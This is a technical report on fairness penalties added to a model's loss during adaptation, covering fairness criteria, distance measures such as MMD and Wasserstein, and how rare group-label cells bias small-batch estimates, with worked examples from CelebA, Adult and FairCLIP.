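# Group balance penalties in model adaptation, and how they behave when groups and classes are very unequal in size

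## What a group balance penalty is and what it can equalise

A group balance penalty is a term added to a model's loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to make the model treat groups of people more alike. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age. The penalty grows with the difference between the groups' distributions of predictions or errors, so the total loss is low only when the model does its task well and that difference is small.

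Engineers can add such a term whenever they train a model, and adaptation is a convenient time to do it. Adaptation means updating some or all parameters of an already trained model for a new task or new data. For example, a hospital might take a network trained on ordinary photographs and tune it on a few thousand of its own scans. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of adaptation with a penalty in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They train an image classifier in the usual way, freeze everything but its last layer, and fit a new last layer with the penalty in the loss. Such penalties are now used in medical imaging, where *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies one to eye scans and chest X-rays, with age, race and sex as the attributes.

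The objective nearly always has the same shape:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between groups

The task loss is whatever the model would minimise anyway, usually cross-entropy, which is low when the model puts high probability on the right label. The penalty strength is λ. When λ is zero, training ignores groups, and when it is very large, reducing the difference between groups takes priority over almost any loss of accuracy. A well-known version is MinDiff, a framework that Prost, Qian and colleagues at Google (2019) describe in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* and have applied to two large production systems. Its distance is a statistical measure of how far apart the two groups' predictions are among examples that share a label.

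A penalty discourages a gap between groups without forbidding it. An engineer could instead set a hard limit, such as a gap of at most five percentage points. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a lemma by Menon and Williamson (2018) that several standard constraints of this kind are equivalent to a penalised problem for a suitable λ. The hard limit and the penalty can therefore produce the same classifier, but the engineer still has to find that λ.

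### Before, during and after training

A penalty acts during training, while other methods do a similar job before or after it. The choice between them depends mostly on what the engineer can access.

Some methods change the data before training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists weighting individual examples, altering labels, and selecting or transforming features. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the main attraction of these methods is that any model can train on the result, but they often come with no strong guarantee about how much accuracy they will lose.

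Other methods change the decision thresholds after training. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold on its score for each group. This needs no retraining, and it can work on models whose parameters the engineer cannot change, such as the closed language models in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025). However, the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) points out that the method therefore cannot be used where the group attribute is missing for privacy reasons or where the law forbids using it.

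A penalty uses the group attribute only during training. In Prost and colleagues' setting, the attribute is available for only a fraction of the training data and never at prediction time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that methods that act during training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Mao and colleagues give a reason to doubt this generalisation for large neural networks, which can satisfy the penalty on the training data but fail it on new data. A penalty also requires access to the model's parameters and a decision about what to equalise.

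### Three criteria and the distributions they match

Y is the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ is the model's prediction and G is the group. Hardt and colleagues state the three criteria that most penalties are meant to promote.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=B). Both groups get positive predictions at the same rate, whatever their true labels. The penalty matches the predictions for everyone in A to the predictions for everyone in B.
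- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=B). The true positive rate is the same in both groups. The penalty matches predictions only among people whose true label is positive.
- Equalized odds: the same equality for Y=1 and also for Y=0, so that true positive rates agree and false positive rates agree. The penalty now has two pairs of distributions to match, one among the positives and one among the negatives.

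Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the group, while equalized odds requires this independence among examples with the same true label (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*).

The gap for each criterion is the size of the departure from equality. For equalized odds, this report uses the larger of the two differences in rates, whereas *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds them together in its penalty. The meaning of "equal opportunity" also varies. Prost and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" for equalising false positive rates, because in their applications a positive prediction is bad for the person (a flagged comment, a rejected loan). *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) applies the same MinDiff penalty to examples whose true label is positive,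 to close the gap in false negative rates. Both uses are legitimate, but they protect different people, so it matters which label an "equal opportunity penalty" conditions on. In this report, the equal opportunity gap always means the difference in true positive rates.

A small invented population makes the criteria concrete. Of 10,000 people, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 30% in A and 10% in B. So A has 2,700 positives and 6,300 negatives, and B has 100 positives and 900 negatives. Here is how five classifiers come out, in per cent for the rates and errors and in percentage points for the gaps:

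| Classifier | Positive rate, A / B | Error, A / B | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 80% of positives and wrongly accepts 10% of negatives, in both groups | 31 / 17 | 13 / 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect in A; accepts a random 30% of B | 30 / 30 | 0 / 34 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Perfect in A; accepts all positives and 200 negatives in B | 30 / 30 | 0 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
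| Rejects everyone | 0 / 0 | 30 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 20 points and no equal opportunity gap. A strong parity penalty would therefore push a model away from the right answers, but an equal opportunity penalty would not. The last row shows that a model that rejects everyone has no gap on any of the three criteria but is useless, so a small gap cannot be interpreted without knowing the model's error.

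Training needs a smooth quantity, so penalties use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* uses the average predicted probability among a group's positives as a soft true positive rate, and the average among its negatives as a soft false positive rate. The formula that Mao and colleagues print for equalized odds adds up the errors on positives and divides by the size of the whole group, not by the number of positives in it. The second classifier in the table satisfies equalized odds exactly and misses 20% of positives in both groups. Those misses are 6% of everyone in A and 2% of everyone in B, so the formula gives a gap of 4 points where there is none. It gives zero when B's positives are missed three times as often as A's. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem in their own method because they fine-tune on data with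 equal numbers in every combination of group and label, which makes the base rates equal, but the problem returns if the formula is applied to unbalanced data.

With more than two groups, there are many pairs to compare. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* instead matches each group to the overall distribution. When one group makes up nine tenths of the data, the overall distribution is nearly the same as that group's, so in practice the matching mostly changes the small groups' distributions.

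### Balance between groups is not balance between classes

In several adaptation methods, "fair" or "balanced" means pushing a model to use its classes (the values of the label) more equally, and the loss doesn't involve groups of people. *FREDOM* (2023), a method for adapting models that label every region of an image, measures fairness by how well the model does on rarer classes. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pulls the model's prediction towards one half for each of two classes, on image features that both classes share.

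Evening out classes can be harmless when they are about equally common, but it goes badly wrong when one is rare. Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, which studies adaptation to unlabelled images in which many classes can be present at once. The widely used diversity term rewards high entropy in the model's average prediction, to stop the model from giving every image the same label. With a separate yes-or-no output for each class, that entropy is highest when the average prediction for each class is 0.5, so the term pushes the model towards finding every class in half of the images. For a class present in a few per cent of them, Büyükbaş and colleagues call this "a large and systematically wrong target".

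The invented population shows that the diversity term has little to do with groups. The overall base rate is 28%, so a model that makes confident predictions and calls half of all people positive must be wrong about at least 22% of the population. The model can fully satisfy the diversity term by accepting 54.4% of group A and 10% of group B, which averages to 50% across the population but leaves a demographic parity gap of 44 points. A group balance penalty does not constrain how common the positive class should be, since parity holds at 5% in both groups as well as at 50%.

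### What happens when base rates differ

The conflict in the first row of the table follows from a line of algebra. A group with base rate p receives positive predictions at the rate

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If equalized odds holds, both groups share the same TPR and FPR, and the difference between their positive rates is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, draw the consequence: both criteria can hold together only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. The second option describes a classifier that accepts deserving and undeserving people at the same rate, which is to say a random one. It also follows that better classifiers have bigger parity gaps. In the table the gap is 14 points for the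 mediocre classifier and 20 for the perfect one.

Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among experienced workers 33% would repay on time, and among young workers 10%. If the bank accepts 30% of applicants in each group, regardless of whether they would repay, every criterion holds but the preselection is useless. If it instead accepts 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, it accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers, so their acceptance rates are no longer equal and parity fails. The bank can restore parity by accepting 30% of each group, while still accepting 70% of those who would repay, but it then wrongly accepts 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and about 26% of the young ones.

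Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of its members who are positive and the share the model calls positive. Under parity, the model calls the same share of both groups positive, say q%. In the invented population, where 30% of A and 10% of B are positive, A's error rate is then at least |30 − q|% and B's at least |q − 10|%. These add up to at least 20 points whatever q is, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. By the same reasoning, if a penalty narrows the parity gap only to 5 points, the two error rates still add up to at least 15 points.

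The bound holds for every classifier, so no architecture, dataset or training trick gets around it. It applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, unweighted by group size, so it leaves open how the error is split between them. The task loss, however, averages over people, so the way to reach parity that increases the loss least is to put the error on the smaller group. In the fourth row of the table, for example, B's error is 20% but the error over everyone is 2%.

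### Whether demographic parity is worth wanting

Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity seriously flawed, for two reasons that they trace to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, as described above, parity rules out even the perfect predictor when the outcome is correlated with the group. Second, parity does not ensure fairness. A lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and still meet the criterion as long as the percentages agree. The third row of the table shows this case, with 70% of B's deserving members turned away. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without ill will, when there is little or no training data for one of the groups. A model trained on too few members of B to tell which ones qualify can still get their acceptance rate right. For a rare group, this seems the more serious objection, because the parity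 gap can be small even when the model's predictions for that group are poor.

Mao and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study for this reason. *FYC* (2026), on fine-tuning detectors of faked faces, calls the problem "fairness through uniformity" and replaces a parity gap with a gap in false positive rates, measured only on real images.

A good reply is that the labels may be wrong. Everything so far has treated Y as the truth, but Y is often a record of past decisions. Suppose that 30% of group B deserve a positive outcome, as in A, but that past officials turned down two thirds of them. The recorded base rate in B is then 10%, as before. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has no equal opportunity gap by those records, yet it rejects 200 of the 300 deserving people in B. A parity penalty would pull B's acceptance rate towards 30%, which is the correct rate. The apparent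 trade-off with accuracy arises here because the model is scored against bad labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) argues more generally that if the unbiased world satisfies parity, an accurate model of that world does too.

Zafar and colleagues accept this reply for recruiting and lending, where the training labels may come from biased human judgments and nobody can tell which labels are correct. Where reliable ground truth exists, they think parity can mislead because it may amount to reverse discrimination against qualified candidates, and they cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 American case. Parity also has the practical advantage of needing no true labels, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as especially relevant in employment, credit and criminal justice for that reason. According to Bargh and colleagues, Dutch investigators used an equivalent measure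 to examine checks on student grants, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when assessing indirect discrimination in cases where profiling selects people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues want institutions to compare base rates before relying on parity. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow in the settings where parity is popular, because nobody knows the base rates without trustworthy labels.

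Equal opportunity can work even when labels are biased, so biased labels are not automatically a reason to prefer parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) builds on a result by Blum and Stangl in which enforcing equal opportunity on the biased records recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. In their model of bias, some members of the disadvantaged group drop out of the data, and each remaining positive has a fixed chance of being recorded as negative. The flips do not depend on the person's features, so the positives that survive in the records are a representative sample of the real ones, and the true positive rate measured on them is correct. The larger group has sound labels and dominates the loss, so the classifier reaches a good true positive rate on that group, and the constraint raises the smaller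 group's rate to match.

The result requires equal true base rates, a classifier that may use the group as an input, and two inequalities relating the size of the disadvantaged group, the strength of the bias and the ordinary noise in the labels. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, with two thirds of its positives mislabelled and no members missing from the data, the inequalities hold as long as the ordinary noise rate stays below about 46%, which is a generous limit. The assumption that labels are flipped at random is more easily violated. If the deserving applicants whom past officials turned down came mainly from one district, the recorded positives no longer represent all deserving applicants, and enforcing equal opportunity on those records reproduces the distortion. Sharma and Deshpande also derive conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier, while Blum and Stangl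 had earlier given an example in which it cannot.

The choice of criterion therefore depends on a judgment about the labels, which tuning cannot replace. If the labels record what happened (a loan repaid, a tumour confirmed by biopsy), there is a strong case for equal opportunity or equalized odds. If they record past decisions and there is reason to think that the groups do not really differ, parity becomes defensible, though it controls only the share of each group that gets a positive prediction, not which people get one.

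### Groups, classes and cells

"Imbalanced data" can mean three different things, and a standard test case shows all of them. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned it into a task in which a model must predict whether hair is blond or dark, with sex as the attribute that might lead it astray. *ExMap* (2024) gives the full breakdown of the 162,770 training images:

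| | Blond | Not blond | All | Base rate of blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 94,509 | 24.2% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 68,261 | 2.0% |
| All | 24,267 | 138,503 | 162,770 | 14.9% |

Group imbalance is mild, with 42% men and 58% women. Class imbalance is moderate, at about one blond person in seven. The severe shortage is in one cell, meaning one combination of a group and a class: blond men make up less than 1% of the images. Someone who checked only the number of men and the number of blond people would find plenty of both. (The word "group" is a trap in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues use it for what is here a cell.)

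The shortage affects accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning, Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% on average but 41.1% on blond men, the worst cell. The rate of blond hair also differs by 22 points between men and women. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a hair-colour classifier that satisfied demographic parity would therefore have error rates for the two groups that sum to at least 22%. Hardly anyone would want parity here, because hair colour in a photograph is about as close to ground truth as labels get.

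That points to equal opportunity or equalized odds, but these criteria are the first to run short of data. Demographic parity compares whole groups, while criteria that condition on the label compare cells (the members of a group who share a label), which can be far smaller. A sample of 1,000 labelled people from the invented population has 100 members of B, of whom 10 are positive. If the model's prediction changes for one member of B, the group's positive prediction rate moves by one percentage point. If that person is one of the ten positives, B's true positive rate moves by ten points.

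A penalty on false positive rates, in the style of Prost and colleagues, would use much steadier estimates than one on true positive rates when negatives outnumber positives. Group B has 90 negatives and 10 positives, and CelebA has 48 times as many non-blond men as blond men. On the CelebA hair-colour task, however, this penalty would miss the problem, because the model misclassifies blond men, who count only towards the true positive rate.

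## Measuring the gap between groups on small batches

A penalty that protects blond men has to compare their scores with those of blond women thousands of times during training, each time on only a few images. The model scores a batch of perhaps 128 examples, the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them, and the process repeats with the next batch. The engineer therefore needs a formula for the distance between two sets of scores, and a way to collect enough scores from each cell for the measured distance to be meaningful. Research papers mostly compare formulas, but for a rare cell the way of collecting scores probably matters more.

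### The distances in use

Suppose set A of people has scores a₁ … aₘ and set B has scores b₁ … bₙ, where a score is the model's predicted probability of the positive class. The sets are whole groups for demographic parity and the positives in each group for equal opportunity.

The simplest distance is the absolute difference in means, |ā − b̄|, or its square. It is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ. For example, if everyone in A scores 0.5, while half of B scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both means are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of B and nobody in A.

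The correlation between score and group, which Google used before MinDiff's current distance, has the same weakness. Prost and colleagues suggest that penalizing it matches the mean and variance of the two groups' scores but not the rest of the distribution. With two groups, it matches only the means, because the correlation is zero whenever they are equal. The correlation also shrinks when a group is rare. If p is the smaller group's share, the correlation equals the difference in means times √(p(1 − p)), divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The same gap therefore gives a correlation about five times smaller at a share of 1% than at 50%.

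MinDiff now uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

squared MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here k is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two scores. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), which is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If both sets come from the same distribution, members of A are as similar to members of B as to each other, and the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so in principle it detects any difference between them.

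The result depends on the kernel length l. Prost and colleagues set it to 0.1 and found that values from about 0.1 to 0.5 worked well, close to the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* also uses 0.1. When l is much larger than the spread of the scores, squared MMD is approximately 2(μ_A − μ_B)²/l², where μ is a set's true mean, so the penalty again measures a difference in means. When l is very small, most pairs have a similarity near zero, and the penalty hardly changes as the groups move closer together.

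The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the score and the attribute:

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/N²

K contains the similarity between every pair of the N scores, L contains the similarity between every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts averages. The attribute can have many values or be continuous, such as exact age. With just two groups, and a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times squared MMD, where p is one group's share of the data. It then detects exactly the same differences as MMD, but the multiplier shrinks quickly as one group becomes rare. Compared with an even split, it is about 8 times smaller when the groups are 90% and 10% of the data, and more than 600 times smaller at 99% and 1%. Reusing a λ tuned on balanced data would in effect switch the penalty off at a 99% to 1% split.

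The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For single scores, as Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, note, it is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions:

W = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

F_A(t) is the share of A that scores at most t, so the difference inside the integral is the gap in positive rates at threshold t. The Wasserstein distance is this gap averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. It needs no kernel, but it can be small even when the gap is large at the threshold the system uses.

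The Sinkhorn distance adds a term to the Wasserstein calculation. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairCLIP*, write it as the minimum, over all plans γ for moving one distribution onto the other, of

average moving cost + ε × H(γ)

where H is a relative entropy that favours spread-out plans. This makes the distance smooth and quick to compute for features with many dimensions. For single scores there is less to gain, because sorting them already gives the exact Wasserstein distance. As written, the formula is also above zero for two identical distributions unless each is a single point, so software often subtracts each distribution's cost of moving onto itself.

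The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence takes logarithms of the same three averages as MMD:

CS = log(average k(a, a′)) + log(average k(b, b′)) − 2 log(average k(a, b))

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, explain geometrically how MMD differs from the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. The kernel turns each group's scores into a vector. MMD measures the straight-line distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them.

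Four invented cases show how the distances differ, with l = 0.1 for both kernel measures. The last column gives the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap in positive rates at any threshold.

| Scores in A / B | Difference in means | Squared MMD | Wasserstein | Cauchy-Schwarz | Largest gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.3 / all 0.7 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 32 | 100 points |
| All 0.3 / all 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 18 | 100 points |
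| All 0.5 / half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 31 | 50 points |
| All 0.49 / all 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 100 points |

Between the first two rows, the gap between the groups shrinks by a quarter, but squared MMD stays at 2.00, so it provides almost no gradient for training. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence falls from 32 to 18. This helps when groups start far apart, though real scores usually overlap enough for MMD to work. A low penalty doesn't guarantee similar decisions for both groups. In the last row, every trainable distance is close to zero, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects all of A and accepts all of B.

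### How the distances compare in experiments

Prost and colleagues compared correlation and MMD penalties on Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They penalised the difference between men's and women's scores among low earners and averaged 20 training runs for each λ. The correlation penalty could not reduce the gap in false positive rates below 2 points, and reaching that level lowered accuracy from 85% to 65%. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to under 1 point with accuracy above 83%. In one of Google's production systems, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD.

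Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on four tabular datasets and CelebA, with two sensitive attributes for each dataset and ten random splits of the data. They also included the Prejudice Remover, which penalises the mutual information between prediction and group. These are their results by sex for Adult and for a CelebA task of predicting whether human labellers called a face "attractive". Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

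| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | CelebA: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 78.1 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Difference in means | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 62.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 65.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
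| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All five penalties are designed for parity and don't use the true label. On Adult, each of them nearly closes the parity gap, but four widen the equal opportunity gap, while Cauchy-Schwarz narrows it. Across the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, Cauchy-Schwarz has the smallest parity gap in five and the smallest equal opportunity gap in nine. On CelebA, every penalty lowers accuracy substantially. The two classes are almost equally common there, so 65% accuracy is not far above chance.

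These results do not establish that Cauchy-Schwarz is the best distance overall. Liu and colleagues applied MMD to the network's internal features rather than its predictions, so their MMD results do not test MinDiff. Also, the 2.3-point gap on Adult was measured at a single threshold. Among people who actually earn more than $50,000, the Cauchy-Schwarz model's average scores for men and women still differ by 15 points, compared with 11 for the difference-in-means model.

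The fairness criterion may matter more than the distance. On ACS-I, a more recent census dataset, Liu and colleagues also tried a plain difference in means computed only among true positives. This gave an equal opportunity gap of 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for Cauchy-Schwarz, but a much larger parity gap (6.3 points compared with 0.8).

The theoretical case for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is also weaker than it seems, because a smaller divergence does not by itself give tighter control over unfairness. Liu and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and they take this as a sign of tighter control. Half of the Kullback-Leibler divergence also never exceeds the full divergence, but using it as the penalty has the same effect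 as halving λ.

None of these datasets has a very rare group. The most uneven split is by race in Adult, at about one to nine, so the comparison can't show which distance works best when a batch contains only one member of a cell.

### Why rare cells spoil the estimate

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so a random batch of 128 contains 1.1 of them on average, compared with 18 blond women. About a third of batches contain no blond men, which leaves the penalty with nothing to compare. Another 37% contain exactly one.

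With so few examples, the estimated gap is wrong in a systematic way. Take the squared difference in means, and let the true means be μ_A and μ_B and the true variances σ_A² and σ_B². The expected square of any quantity is the square of its expectation plus its variance. The difference ā − b̄ has the expectation μ_A − μ_B, and because the examples are independent its variance is σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n. So

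expected penalty = (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n

The engineer wants to reduce the first term. The other two come from sampling and are positive even when the groups have identical distributions. If a batch has 18 blond women and 1 blond man, and the variance in both cells is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), these two terms add up to 0.04/18 + 0.04/1 = 0.042. The square root is about 0.205, so sampling noise alone produces an average penalty as large as a true gap of about 20 points would. A true gap of 10 points would add only 0.01.

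This excess depends on the variances, so the model can lower it by making its scores less varied. A constant excess would do no harm, because training responds to changes in the loss. The same reduction in variance lowers the excess 18 times as much for blond men as for blond women. Halving the standard deviation in both cells cuts the excess by three quarters without changing any real gap. In a single batch, the penalty pulls the one blond man's score towards the women's average. If he scores 0.9 and they average 0.7, the penalty lowers his score even though it was right.

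How much harm flattening the scores does depends on the criterion. For equal opportunity, everyone in a cell has the same label, so a perfect model would give them all the same score. Flattening is then compatible with accuracy, although the penalty is equally low whether everyone scores 0.3 or 1. For demographic parity, a group contains both positives and negatives, so flattening a small group's scores destroys the differences that separate them.

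The problem also affects penalties that compare more than means. Rychener and colleagues prove that, for a family of distances that includes MMD, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov, the expected penalty on a sample is at least as large as the true penalty. It is strictly larger when the two distributions are the same and the scores vary at all.

A narrow kernel makes the problem worse for MMD. Prost and colleagues' formula includes each score's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so when a batch has only one blond man, the average similarity among blond men is 1 however much their scores vary. For bell-shaped scores with the same variance of 0.04 and l = 0.1, the expected squared MMD is about 0.80 when there is no gap, while a true gap of 10 points would contribute 0.028. The excess is nearly 30 times the signal, compared with 4 times for the squared difference in means. This was a minor concern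 in Prost and colleagues' own experiment, because they used batches of 256 and about a third of the people in Adult are women.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to fix the number of examples from each cell in every batch. A batch of 128 could contain 32 blond women, 32 blond men, 32 non-blond women and 32 non-blond men. Every batch then allows a comparison, and the excess falls to 0.04/32 + 0.04/32 = 0.0025, equivalent to a gap of 5 points.

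The first drawback is that the task loss now treats blond men as a quarter of the population unless the engineer weights their examples back down. Weighting rare cells up on purpose is a separate remedy for imbalance. Rychener and colleagues avoid this drawback by fixing the counts at the groups' natural proportions. That works for moderately small groups, but a batch would need about 235 CelebA images to include two blond men.

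Drawing the penalty's examples from a separate stream leaves the task loss unchanged. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, implements MinDiff this way. According to TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, the engineer prepares the original training set, a set of examples from the sensitive group, and a set of examples from outside it. If the aim is to equalise false positive rates, the last two sets contain only examples with negative labels. The sensitive-group examples are used only to calculate the penalty. Each training step takes one batch from each of the three sets, and TensorFlow's published code uses 32 examples for a penalty batch. If both penalty batches are that size, the model processes 64 extra examples at every step.

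Both methods repeat the rare examples. One pass through CelebA takes about 1,270 batches of 128, and there are only 1,387 blond men to draw from:

| Blond women / blond men in each penalty batch | Expected squared gap when the true gap is zero | Equivalent gap | Uses of each blond man per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 1 (typical random batch) | 0.0422 | 20.5 points | 1 |
| 32 / 32 | 0.0025 | 5 points | 29 |
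| 128 / 128 | 0.0006 | 2.5 points | 117 |
| 800 / 800 | 0.0001 | 1 point | 734 |

Sampling the same 1,387 men repeatedly makes the estimate more precise for them but adds no information about other men. A large network can memorise these men and satisfy the penalty only on the training data. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* documents this failure for MinDiff.

Running averages use each example in more than one estimate of the gap without showing it to the model more often. The training program stores a mean score for each cell and updates it only when a batch includes members of that cell, moving it, say, 5% of the way towards the cell's mean in that batch. At 5%, the stored mean varies about as much as an average of 39 batches would, which reduces the equivalent gap in the CelebA example from 20 points to about 3.

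The program can remove even that remainder by using only the stored means, taken before the current batch, to determine how large the gap is and which group is ahead. It uses the current batch only to determine how to change the parameters to move each group's mean. The sampling errors in the stored means and the current batch are then independent, so they no longer multiply into a positive excess. The drawback is that the stored mean for blond men describes the model as it was almost 30 batches earlier on average, which is tolerable when adaptation changes the model slowly but risky when it changes it fast. Stored means are also only enough to compute the difference in means. For MMD or Wasserstein, the program has to keep a list of recent scores for each cell.

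Rychener and colleagues remove the excess by changing the formula. For MMD, they leave out each score's similarity to itself and average over the remaining pairs, so they divide the within-group sum for n examples by n(n − 1) instead of n². For the squared difference in means, the equivalent correction subtracts each cell's sample variance divided by its count. The estimate is then right on average at any batch size, as long as each group has at least two members in the batch.

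A batch drawn from a random stream often has fewer than two examples from one group. With blond men as the rare group, this would happen in about 70% of batches of 128. Rychener and colleagues therefore keep adding examples to a batch until both groups have two. This biases the task loss toward the group that was short, because the last example added always comes from that group. They correct the bias by giving the two examples from that group slightly more than half their usual weight.

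Their experiments suggest that the correction matters. On a drug-use dataset with 1,413 training examples, the ordinary estimator gave a different balance of accuracy and fairness for each batch size, while the corrected one gave nearly the same good balance at every size. In a simulated regression task, training with the ordinary estimator stopped improving after about 500 examples with batches of 4. With batches of 50, it improved more slowly but was still improving after 4,000 examples. The corrected estimator did well with batches of 4. On the drug data, it also did about as well as a rival method that computes a Sinkhorn penalty on the full dataset at every step, and training took 7 seconds instead of 416.

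The corrected estimate is still noisy. In batches with 18 blond women, 2 blond men and no true gap, the corrected squared gap averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.04, four times the 0.01 that a 10-point gap would add. It is also negative in many batches, which rules out taking a square root or a logarithm. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is built from logarithms, so it has no equally simple correction. For a cell as rare as blond men, it seems most sensible to combine a separate stream that has a few dozen examples per cell with the corrected formula for MMD or the difference in means. The stream reduces the noise, and the correction removes the 5 points of false gap that the stream leaves.

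### Does a smaller distance mean a fairer model?

FairCLIP is a useful test because an independent team has repeated it. CLIP is a model that learns to give matching images and texts a high similarity score. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on eye scans and clinical notes from 7,000 patients, without using the diagnosis as a label. Their penalty is the sum, over all groups, of the Sinkhorn distance between the group's similarity scores and those of the whole batch. To diagnose glaucoma after training, the model compares a scan with two short texts, one for glaucoma and one for its absence, and picks the closer one.

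Luo and colleagues report that FairCLIP significantly improves both fairness and accuracy, but in their results fairness worsened with the larger of two versions of CLIP. With the smaller version, the parity gap by race fell from 15.4 to 6.1 points. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it, rose from 67.8% to 70.2%. With the larger version, AUC rose slightly, but both the parity gap and the equalized odds gap widened for all four attributes (race, gender, ethnicity and language). The parity gap by race grew from 10.1 to 17.8 points.

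Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiment in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*. With the smaller version of CLIP and a penalty on race, the Sinkhorn distance, which the penalty targets, fell from about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31 for Black patients, and from about 4,800 to 29 for Asian patients. But the parity gap by race rose from 8.8 to 11.8 points, and AUC fell from 70.1% to 66.3%. These results show that the distance can fall more than a hundredfold with no visible benefit. They don't prove that the penalty made the model less fair, because each figure averages only three runs and the parity gaps vary by about 6 points between runs.

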